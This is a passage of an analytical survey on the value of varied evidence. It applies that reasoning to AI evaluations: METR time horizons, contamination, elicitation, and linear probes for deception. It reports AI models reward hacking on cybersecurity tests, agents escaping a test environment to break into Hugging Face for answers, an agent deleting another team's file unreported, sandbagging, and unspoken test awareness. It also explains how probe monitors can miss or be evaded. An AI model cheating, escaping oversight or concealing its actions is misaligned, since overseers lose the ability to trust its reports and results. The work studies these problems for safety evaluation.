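Philosophers disagree about why varied evidence is valuable, and some doubt that it is especially valuable. Wimsatt makes the classic case in its favour, calling a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. A chain of reasoning fails if any step is wrong, but *m* independent arguments, each with a probability *p* of being wrong, all fail with probability *p*^*m*. If two arguments each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in 400.

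With the 3-point bias, two channels fail together on one false claim in 33, about twelve times as often as Wimsatt's formula gives. Adding more channels hardly reduces that rate. Wimsatt called the result illusory robustness and warned that even the best investigators can overlook a failure of independence for a long time.

His main case concerns group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models, built by different biologists, implied that group selection should rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that selection between groups could overpower selection between individuals. Wade re-examined the models and identified five simplifying assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Each assumption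 was unrealistic and made group selection look weaker.

Wimsatt attributes the pattern to shared habits of simplification, such as treating a group as just a collection of individuals. A common prejudice against group selection doesn't explain it, because some of the modellers were sympathetic to the idea. Recruiting people with opposing views would not have removed the bias these habits produced.

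### When repeating a test confirms more

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann compared ways of testing a hypothesis with instruments that might be faulty. They found that two positive results from one instrument can sometimes confirm a hypothesis more strongly than positive results from two independent instruments.

In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser that ignores the truth. To reproduce the channel in the example, suppose that it is reliable with probability 0.75 and otherwise reports a positive 20 percent of the time. It then detects 80 percent of true claims and errs on 5 percent of false ones, as before. Two independent instruments again give a ratio of 256. If one instrument reports two positives, the ratio is

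(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2²) / (0.25 × 0.2²) = 76.

Independent instruments are better here, but a second reading from the same instrument still helps. An instrument that gave random readings would probably have produced at least one negative, so two positives suggest that this one is reliable.

If an instrument is poor enough, this effect can outweigh the benefit of variety. Suppose an instrument is reliable with probability 0.2 and otherwise reports a positive 10 percent of the time. Positive reports from two independent instruments of this kind give a ratio of about 12, while two positive reports from the same instrument give 26. By their formula, repetition is better only when an instrument misses more than half of all true claims, and the channel in the earlier example misses 20 percent.

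Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that faulty scientific instruments seldom behave like randomisers. In 2011, the OPERA physics collaboration announced that neutrinos from CERN appeared to travel faster than light. Critics suspected an undiscovered systematic error, which running the same experiment again would probably have reproduced. The ICARUS experiment provided a more useful check because it used a different detector, although an error in the shared neutrino beam would still have affected both experiments. Faults in OPERA's equipment turned out to have caused the result.

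Claveau therefore assumes that an unreliable source always gives the same answer. Under this assumption, a second positive result from the same source adds nothing, and the ratio in the example stays at 16. Two fully independent sources always provide more confirmation than one source used twice.

He then allows for degrees of independence, from 0 (the sources are always reliable or biased together) to 1 (fully independent). If δ is the degree of independence, the ratio for two of the channels in the example is

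(0.6 + 0.2^(1 + δ)) / 0.05^(1 + δ).

This ratio rises from 16 to 256 as δ goes from 0 to 1, but it is only about 62 at δ = 0.5. When δ is about 0.17, both channels are wrong together as often as they are with the 3-point bias, and the ratio is 25. The earlier calculation gave 21 because it treated detections of true claims as independent, while Claveau's model makes them partly shared.

In Claveau's model, more independence can occasionally reduce confirmation, but only if each source has less than about an 18 percent chance of being reliable. Claveau and Grenier found in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that this limit no longer applies when sources test different consequences of a hypothesis. In one of their cases, a source has a 75 percent chance of being reliable, and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 percent. A positive result for one predicted consequence raises that probability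 to 79 percent, but a positive result from the same source for a second consequence then lowers it to 67 percent.

The hypothesis makes each consequence only 33 percent likely, so both occurring would be somewhat surprising. A source biased towards positives would report both anyway, and the probability of such a bias rises from 8 percent to 39 percent and then to 67 percent. The third positive in the example lowers the ratio from 21 to 17 for the same reason. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the benefit of variety is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

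All of these results depend on how a model represents a faulty source. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that in both earlier models, an unreliable instrument provides no information. It proposes instruments that make random errors even when reliable, and biased ones that don't always give the same answer. This seems more realistic. In the example, letting the bias fail one time in ten cut the value of two positives and a negative from 317 to 41.

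### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that philosophers have focused too much on independence. His main example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. The botanist Robert Brown saw it in pollen in 1827 and wondered whether it occurred only in that plant, or only in living matter. He tried other kinds of pollen and then powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and the motion persisted. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin cited such experiments as evidence that molecules in the liquid were pushing the particles.

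These experiments were far from independent. Many used the same liquid and suspended the particles in the same way, so learning that one was misleading would have cast doubt on the rest. But each ruled out an explanation that earlier experiments had left open. For example, powdered stone should have stayed still if a vital force caused the motion, but it moved. For Schupbach, a new test is valuable when people would expect a positive result if the claim is true and a negative result if a remaining rival explanation is true.

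This account fits the example well. With the 3-point bias, the main rival explanation for two positives is the bias itself, which accounts for almost 99 percent of the cases where both channels are positive but the claim is false. A positive from a third channel with the same bias doesn't help rule out the bias, and it lowers the ratio to 17. If the third channel has the same 80 and 5 percent rates but shares no errors with the others, a positive raises the ratio to about 337.

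Investigating the bias directly could be better still. If researchers ruled it out, each channel's error rate on false claims would fall from 5 to about 2 percent, and the original two positives would have a ratio of about 1,500. But they would have to think of the bias first, and Schupbach's account is much less useful for rival explanations nobody has considered than for ones researchers can name.

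*Variety of evidence in multimessenger astronomy* (2022) applies similar reasoning to the kilonova model of neutron-star mergers. It treats varied evidence as a way to eliminate weaker alternatives and stresses the order and timing of observations. Timing also helped with AT2025ulz, whose second peak was evidence against an ordinary kilonova.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that Schupbach's account works for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it applies to most agreement between theoretical models. Suppose that several models of an epidemic all predict that a treatment programme will eradicate a disease. The programme's effectiveness can explain these predictions only if the models are good enough to detect whether it would work. Harris argues that this condition fails when the models make incompatible assumptions about the same disease. The worked example avoids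 the problem by starting with known rates of detection and error, which researchers comparing untested models do not have.

### One reliable channel

In *Seeing Things* (2014), Robert Hudson questions whether agreement between methods, or robustness, has the special value that philosophers claim for it. He examines five episodes from the history of science and argues that robustness did not play the part in them that others had supposed. In his alternative, scientists rely on a method that they have good reason to think is reliable. A 2014 review of the book, *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning*, takes its title from this contrast.

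Mesosomes are one of the disputed cases. Schupbach treats their rejection as a failure of robustness, since they appeared with some sample preparation methods but not others. Stegenga and Menon report Hudson's view that scientists were persuaded less by the pattern of agreement than by evidence from one method they considered more reliable.

The example supports Hudson when the shared bias is large. A single channel that detected 80 percent of true claims and wrongly accepted 1 percent of false ones would have a ratio of 80. No number of channels with the 3-point bias could match it, because their combined ratio cannot exceed 33. But two of the original channels with independent errors reach 256, and the single channel would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.3 percent to equal that. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was that low, researchers would have to test it on nearly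 1,000 claims they knew to be false and get no false alarms.

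## What can behavioural tests establish about a capability?

Evaluators rarely have hundreds of models known to lack a capability, so they can't directly measure a behavioural test's false positive rate. They usually treat a model's score as a measure of its ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this step depends on a theory of what the capability is, which evaluators seldom state.

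### From a score to a claim

Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) implicitly rely on classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century to test people. It treats an observed score *φ* as a true score *θ* plus a random error *ε*. The error averages to zero, so a longer test gives a more accurate result.

Jo and Wilson object that a language model's mistakes also depend systematically on the wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding text. For question *i*, a more realistic equation is

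*φ*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ + *s*(wording) + *r*(settings) + *g*(context) + *ε*ᵢ.

Averaging over many questions removes *ε* but not a shift that all the questions share, as with the correlated measurements in the previous section. Evaluators risk such a shift when they run a whole benchmark with the same settings.

Other theories draw different conclusions from the same answers. Under item response theory, questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong test-takers from weak ones, so two models with equal scores can receive different ability estimates. Cognitive diagnostic models instead list the skills that each question needs. A model with those skills still fails sometimes (a slip), and a model without them sometimes succeeds (a guess). The likelihood ratio for one correct answer is therefore

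(1 − slip probability) / guess probability.

If a model with the capability fails 10 percent of the time, it is 3.6 times as likely to answer a four-option question correctly as a model that guesses at random (0.9 / 0.25). For a practical task that an unskilled model would pass only 1 percent of the time, the ratio is 90. A leaked answer or a flaw in the grading makes an unskilled model more likely to pass, so a pass is weaker evidence of the capability.

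### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, bases its measure on a fairly explicit theory that tasks that take skilled people longer are harder for AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The suite behind most of the published figures has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. A model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

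METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success against the logarithm of human time. If *t* is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the two horizons are 12 hours and 70 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. The same curve gives the model a 30 percent chance of completing a 48-hour task, although the suite had no task longer than 30 hours.

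The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time a model spends on them, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The 50 percent chance of success is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating an attempt therefore often adds little information, so METR estimates its uncertainty by resampling groups of similar tasks as well as single attempts.

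Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
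| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50 percent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80 percent horizon, so which model ranks higher depends on how much reliability a user needs. The models may be easier to separate than their overlapping intervals make them look, because every model attempts the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would raise all their horizons together.

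On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

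### When a model outgrows the tasks

To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need tasks that it usually fails. In the suite METR used until the November update, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that horizons above that length were unreliable. The human times were also least reliable for long tasks, since METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of at least eight hours and had estimated the rest.

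Adding longer tasks helps narrow the interval. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 an interval of 1.8 to 20.4 hours. This narrowed to the interval in the table after METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

When a test has few hard tasks, the estimated time horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which made its fitted curve shallower. In a March analysis, METR (2026) counted every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This made the curve steeper and lowered the model's 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the model was now credited with more successes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent.

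Noise in the human times probably also inflates the longest horizons, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

Noisy estimates can still reveal large changes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but she concluded from it that her forecasts were much too low. The time horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, is close to the 40 hours in her January forecast.

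The trend is more certain than the horizons of individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every model's horizon by a factor of about 2.3, which would shift the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

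Even if the doubling time is reliable, each doubling may not be an equal gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

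### Leaked questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, raises scores. If a fraction *c* of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, a model with a true success rate of *θ* scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*θ*. With 15 percent of the questions leaked, a model with a true success rate of 50 percent scores 57.5 percent.

Researchers can leak test questions simply by using them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an earlier audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that the studies had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models in a year.

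METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private. When it left out the public ones, most models' 50 percent time horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 percent, and some rose. Opus 4.6 was the exception, with its horizon falling 40 percent to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of public tasks in which the model optimises machine-learning code. Contamination could explain this, but METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of task and that a few tasks have too much influence on the estimate. Opus 4.6 also does well on such work elsewhere, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Comparing matched public and private tasks would separate the two explanations better.

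### Gamed graders

Many behavioural tests rely on a program to decide whether an attempt succeeded. A model can sometimes satisfy the program without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking, and its score goes up if nobody notices. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

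In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much cheating inflates a score. The study ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed in 41.5 percent of runs but solved the task legitimately in only 26.1 percent, so more than a third of the passes were false alarms. The strictest warning cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

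When evaluators find that a model has cheated, they have to decide how to score those runs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Counting them as failures may make the estimate too low, because the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Excluding them may make it too high if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

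### Tasks unlike real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas much real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project, and other people's judgement. Someone who treats a time horizon as a claim about jobs is therefore likely to overestimate what models can do. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was scored on overall quality instead of by automatic checks.

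The human completion times add to the problem. METR's contractors had little background on each task, so someone familiar with the project would probably finish sooner. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours.

The November update tested judgement more directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

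Tests on actual work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Two of the six lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates METR-style horizons at 80 percent reliability that are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from scores on Epoch's index, and because the companies' tasks differ from METR's in other ways besides realism.

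### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation lowers scores. METR tries to limit this by using a small set of practice tasks to adjust the tools and software around a model before the main test. Academic studies often test an older or cheaper model with no tools.

Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records of papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. The tested models trailed the best public model at the time of testing by a median of 10.45 points on Epoch's index, on which GPT-5 scores 150, and this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

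The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4 percent of the papers the audit examined in full gave the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most dates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

Readers often cannot tell how hard the researchers tried to bring out a model's ability. Reasoning models can work through a problem at length before answering, but only 21.2 percent of the full papers on them disclosed whether this feature was on. About half of all abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Nine separate shortcomings that each reduced a model's performance by 10 percent would together leave only 39 percent of it, although Gringras and Salahshoor caution that such losses interact in practice. They did not repeat any of the studies with better models, so the audit doesn't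 show how many of the conclusions were wrong.

Weak elicitation most weakens claims that a model cannot do something. The channel in the previous section gave a positive result for 80 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones. A negative result from it has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.95, or about 5 to 1 against the capability. If poor prompting makes the test detect only 20 percent of true capabilities, the ratio becomes 0.80 / 0.95, or about 1.2 to 1 against. A negative result is then almost no evidence that the capability is absent, like IceCube's failure to see neutrinos from the 2017 merger. A model that recognises the test might also underperform on purpose.

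A legitimate success on a behavioural test is stronger evidence that a model can do a particular task than a failure is that it can't. A model may fail because the evaluators prompted it badly, but bad prompting wouldn't make it solve a difficult new task.

### Developers with and without AI

Two careful behavioural measures can disagree because they test different claims. METR's first time-horizon results, from March 2025, showed that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months. In the same period, METR ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI tools helped experienced programmers.

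Sixteen developers chose 246 real tasks from open-source projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent.

This did not refute the time horizon, because completing a self-contained task alone is different from helping an expert who already knows the code and has to check every change. The developers' forecast and their later impression also show that estimates from the same people can agree and still both be wrong.

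METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a follow-up study that more recent AI does speed developers up materially, but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and the developer withholds the tasks it speeds up, the trial will find no benefit. The true gain was therefore probably larger than the gain in the raw data. Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on a single task harder to define.

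### Cheating as a risk claim

Evaluators can also test claims about risk rather than capability, such as how often a model cheats. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with 17 safety benchmarks, including one for reward hacking. The tracker defines a model's reward hacking score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

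Of the 20 models Gray Swan tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The largest differences are convincing, but the small ones may not be. Because the score is an average over 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 percent. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach 62.8 percent. Repeating each scenario shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but does little to show how the model would behave in others.

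It is harder to judge how far these rates apply outside the test. Scenarios with unusually tempting shortcuts would overstate how often a model cheats in ordinary work, while a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would cause the rates to understate it. Contamination would probably also make a model look safer, since a developer could train it to behave well in the known scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this. Undetected cheating makes a model look both safer and more capable than it is.

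## What can internal probes add to behavioural tests?

A model that cheats without leaving evidence in its output will pass a behavioural test for cheating. Its internal activity may still differ from that of a model doing honest work, and researchers can train a probe to detect the difference. A linear probe, the simplest type, takes little extra computation because the model already computes the internal activity.

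### How a linear probe works

At each layer, a language model represents every token of a text as an activation vector, a list of numbers usually thousands long. To build a linear probe, researchers run the model on many example texts and record the vectors from one layer. They label each text 1 if it contains what they want to detect, such as a lie, and 0 if it doesn't.

The probe converts the vectors for a text into a single score. In the version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, a text with *n* tokens has the score

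1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*.

Each *x* is the activation vector of one token, and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. *w*·*x* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and *b* is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that give the smallest total penalty on the labelled texts. The penalty is −ln(score) for a text labelled 1 and −ln(1 − score) for a text labelled 0, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties.

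The probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers can set the threshold by scoring ordinary texts that weren't used to fit the probe and choosing the value that only 1 percent of the scores exceed. The false-alarm rate is then 1 percent, at least for texts of that kind. Kramár and colleagues, who wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack because real attacks are very rare.

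Many studies also report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The final step is to test the probe on kinds of data it was not fitted to. Kramár and colleagues fitted their linear probe to short prompts, and it missed 14 percent of the attacks in new short prompts. When they buried attacks in up to a million tokens of computer code, it missed 99 percent. It failed because its formula averages over the whole prompt, and a 1,000-token request makes up only about a thousandth of a million-token prompt. A more complex probe, which used the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens instead of the average, missed only 3 percent of the buried attacks, but it missed 42 percent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as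 stories.

### Apollo's deception probe

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained a linear probe to detect strategic deception. A model deceives strategically when it tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Apollo trained the probe on simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Apollo presented each fact as the model's own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The answer was identical both times, so the probe had to rely on what the instruction had changed inside the model. Apollo also left out the last five tokens of each answer to keep the probe from learning whether the completed statement was true.

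Apollo then tested the probe on much more elaborate deception. In one scenario, a model acting as a stock trader used an illegal tip and then had to answer its manager's questions about the trade. In another, a model deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports the results as AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The probe detected 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

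A probe trained on trivia could detect attempts to conceal insider trading, but Natarajan and colleagues note that it sometimes also flagged completely honest responses. Later work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that a probe performs at the lower end of Apollo's range, catching 95 percent of deceptive responses with 1 percent false alarms. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 responses include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1 percent of the 99,900 honest responses, or 999. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

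95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7 percent.

An alarm raises the odds of deception 95-fold, but those odds start at 1 to 999, so most alarms are false. The neutrino count at one detector in 1987 was unconvincing by itself for the same reason. For nine alarms in ten to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 9,500 without reducing the share of deception caught.

The alarms would still be useful for deciding what to examine. Reviewers could find 95 percent of the deceptive responses by reading only the flagged ones, about 1 percent of the total, provided they recognised the deception. If a second channel had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the probe's, about 90 percent of the responses flagged by both would be deceptive.

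A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a low false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects when AI agents falsify something. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns (a turn is a single step in a run), the probe caught 57 percent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 percent, it caught only 19 percent. False alarms also become more likely in longer runs. If errors on different turns were independent, an honest run of 20 turns would have an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm at the stricter threshold.

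In this study, the researchers replayed runs by Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and recorded that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The probe could therefore respond only to what was in the transcripts, not to anything Gemini had computed but did not output. This made it closer to a behavioural test of Gemini than to an internal probe of it, even though it used GLM's internal activity.

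### Unfamiliar kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested Apollo's method on ten sets of responses from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The average AUROC was 0.689. The probe did very well on a game in which the model had explicit instructions to lie (0.984). Its AUROC was 0.374 on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The AUROC on deliberate underperformance was 0.518, compared with more than 0.96 in Apollo's study. The two studies used different models, which may explain some of that gap.

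Probes fitted to the same kind of deception they were tested on did far better, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The model's activations therefore contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers, but the general probe had learned the wrong pattern for many of the lies. The instructions used to produce the training examples explained 71 percent of the differences in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of facts explained less than 3 percent.

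Natarajan and colleagues recommend separate probes for separate threats. When they picked the best specialised instructions for each set, the average AUROC rose to 0.797. That number is somewhat inflated, because they chose each winner after seeing its results on the set. A single probe they selected in advance reached 0.721.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to build a general detector from broader data. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and their strongest probes combine information from many tokens and several layers. They tested these probes on agents with an ordinary job and a secret instruction to do something else too. After each action, they inserted a question such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They then compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No" answers.

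On 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena test, the probes' AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model judging the agents' actions from the transcript. Performance improved as the researchers added training data. This is good evidence that some earlier failures came from narrow training rather than a basic limit of probes.

However, the comparison with the language-model monitors may favour the probes, because the monitors had access to neither the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) nor its written reasoning, while an agent's activations can reflect everything in its context. A probe that only detected the secret instruction would not have done well, because steps before the agent began the secret task counted as honest. But all of these agents were following instructions, and a model that sabotaged its work without being told to might have different internal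 activity.

### Reading activity as text

Interpretability is the study of how models work internally. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on research likely to improve safety within 18 months.

Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less effective way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

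*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation vector in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the vector from that description. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

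This method needs no labelled examples, so researchers do not have to decide in advance what to look for. But the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for matching what the model is computing, so a description could be plausible but partly wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

### Information the model does not use

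Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in language models, including grammatical categories and sentence length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that finding information in a network supports only limited conclusions. An agent that reads a report about somebody else's sabotage will probably have activations related to sabotage, even if it does its own job honestly.

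To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to make a causal intervention, which means changing the model's internal activity and seeing whether the output changes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when researchers added a statement that the user intended harm.

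The researchers traced the errors to features, which are patterns of activity associated with recognisable concepts. Features related to harm and refusal reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent. A probe might have detected that feature, but only suppressing it could show that it caused most of the errors.

The score of 48.1 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A model that identified the correct answer and always chose the other would have scored close to zero. The result is more consistent with a model that has partly lost access to the answer than with one that consistently withholds it, although a mixture of honest and deliberately wrong answers could produce the same score. Anthropic presents these experiments as preliminary.

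Someone who saw only the answers given under the harmful framing might have concluded that the model did not know the material. A failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, and internal methods can help evaluators interpret it. They are less useful for predicting whether a model can finish a long task. If a task has 100 steps and the model has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right, it will get all of them right only about 37 percent of the time. A probe might show that the model knows what to do at a particular step, but not whether it will notice its mistakes, recover from them and keep going. If a model has legitimately completed the task, evaluators don't need a probe to establish that it can.

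Probes bear more directly on risk claims, which often depend on whether a model internally represents a statement as false or an action as against its instructions.

### Can behaviour alone show that a model is safe?

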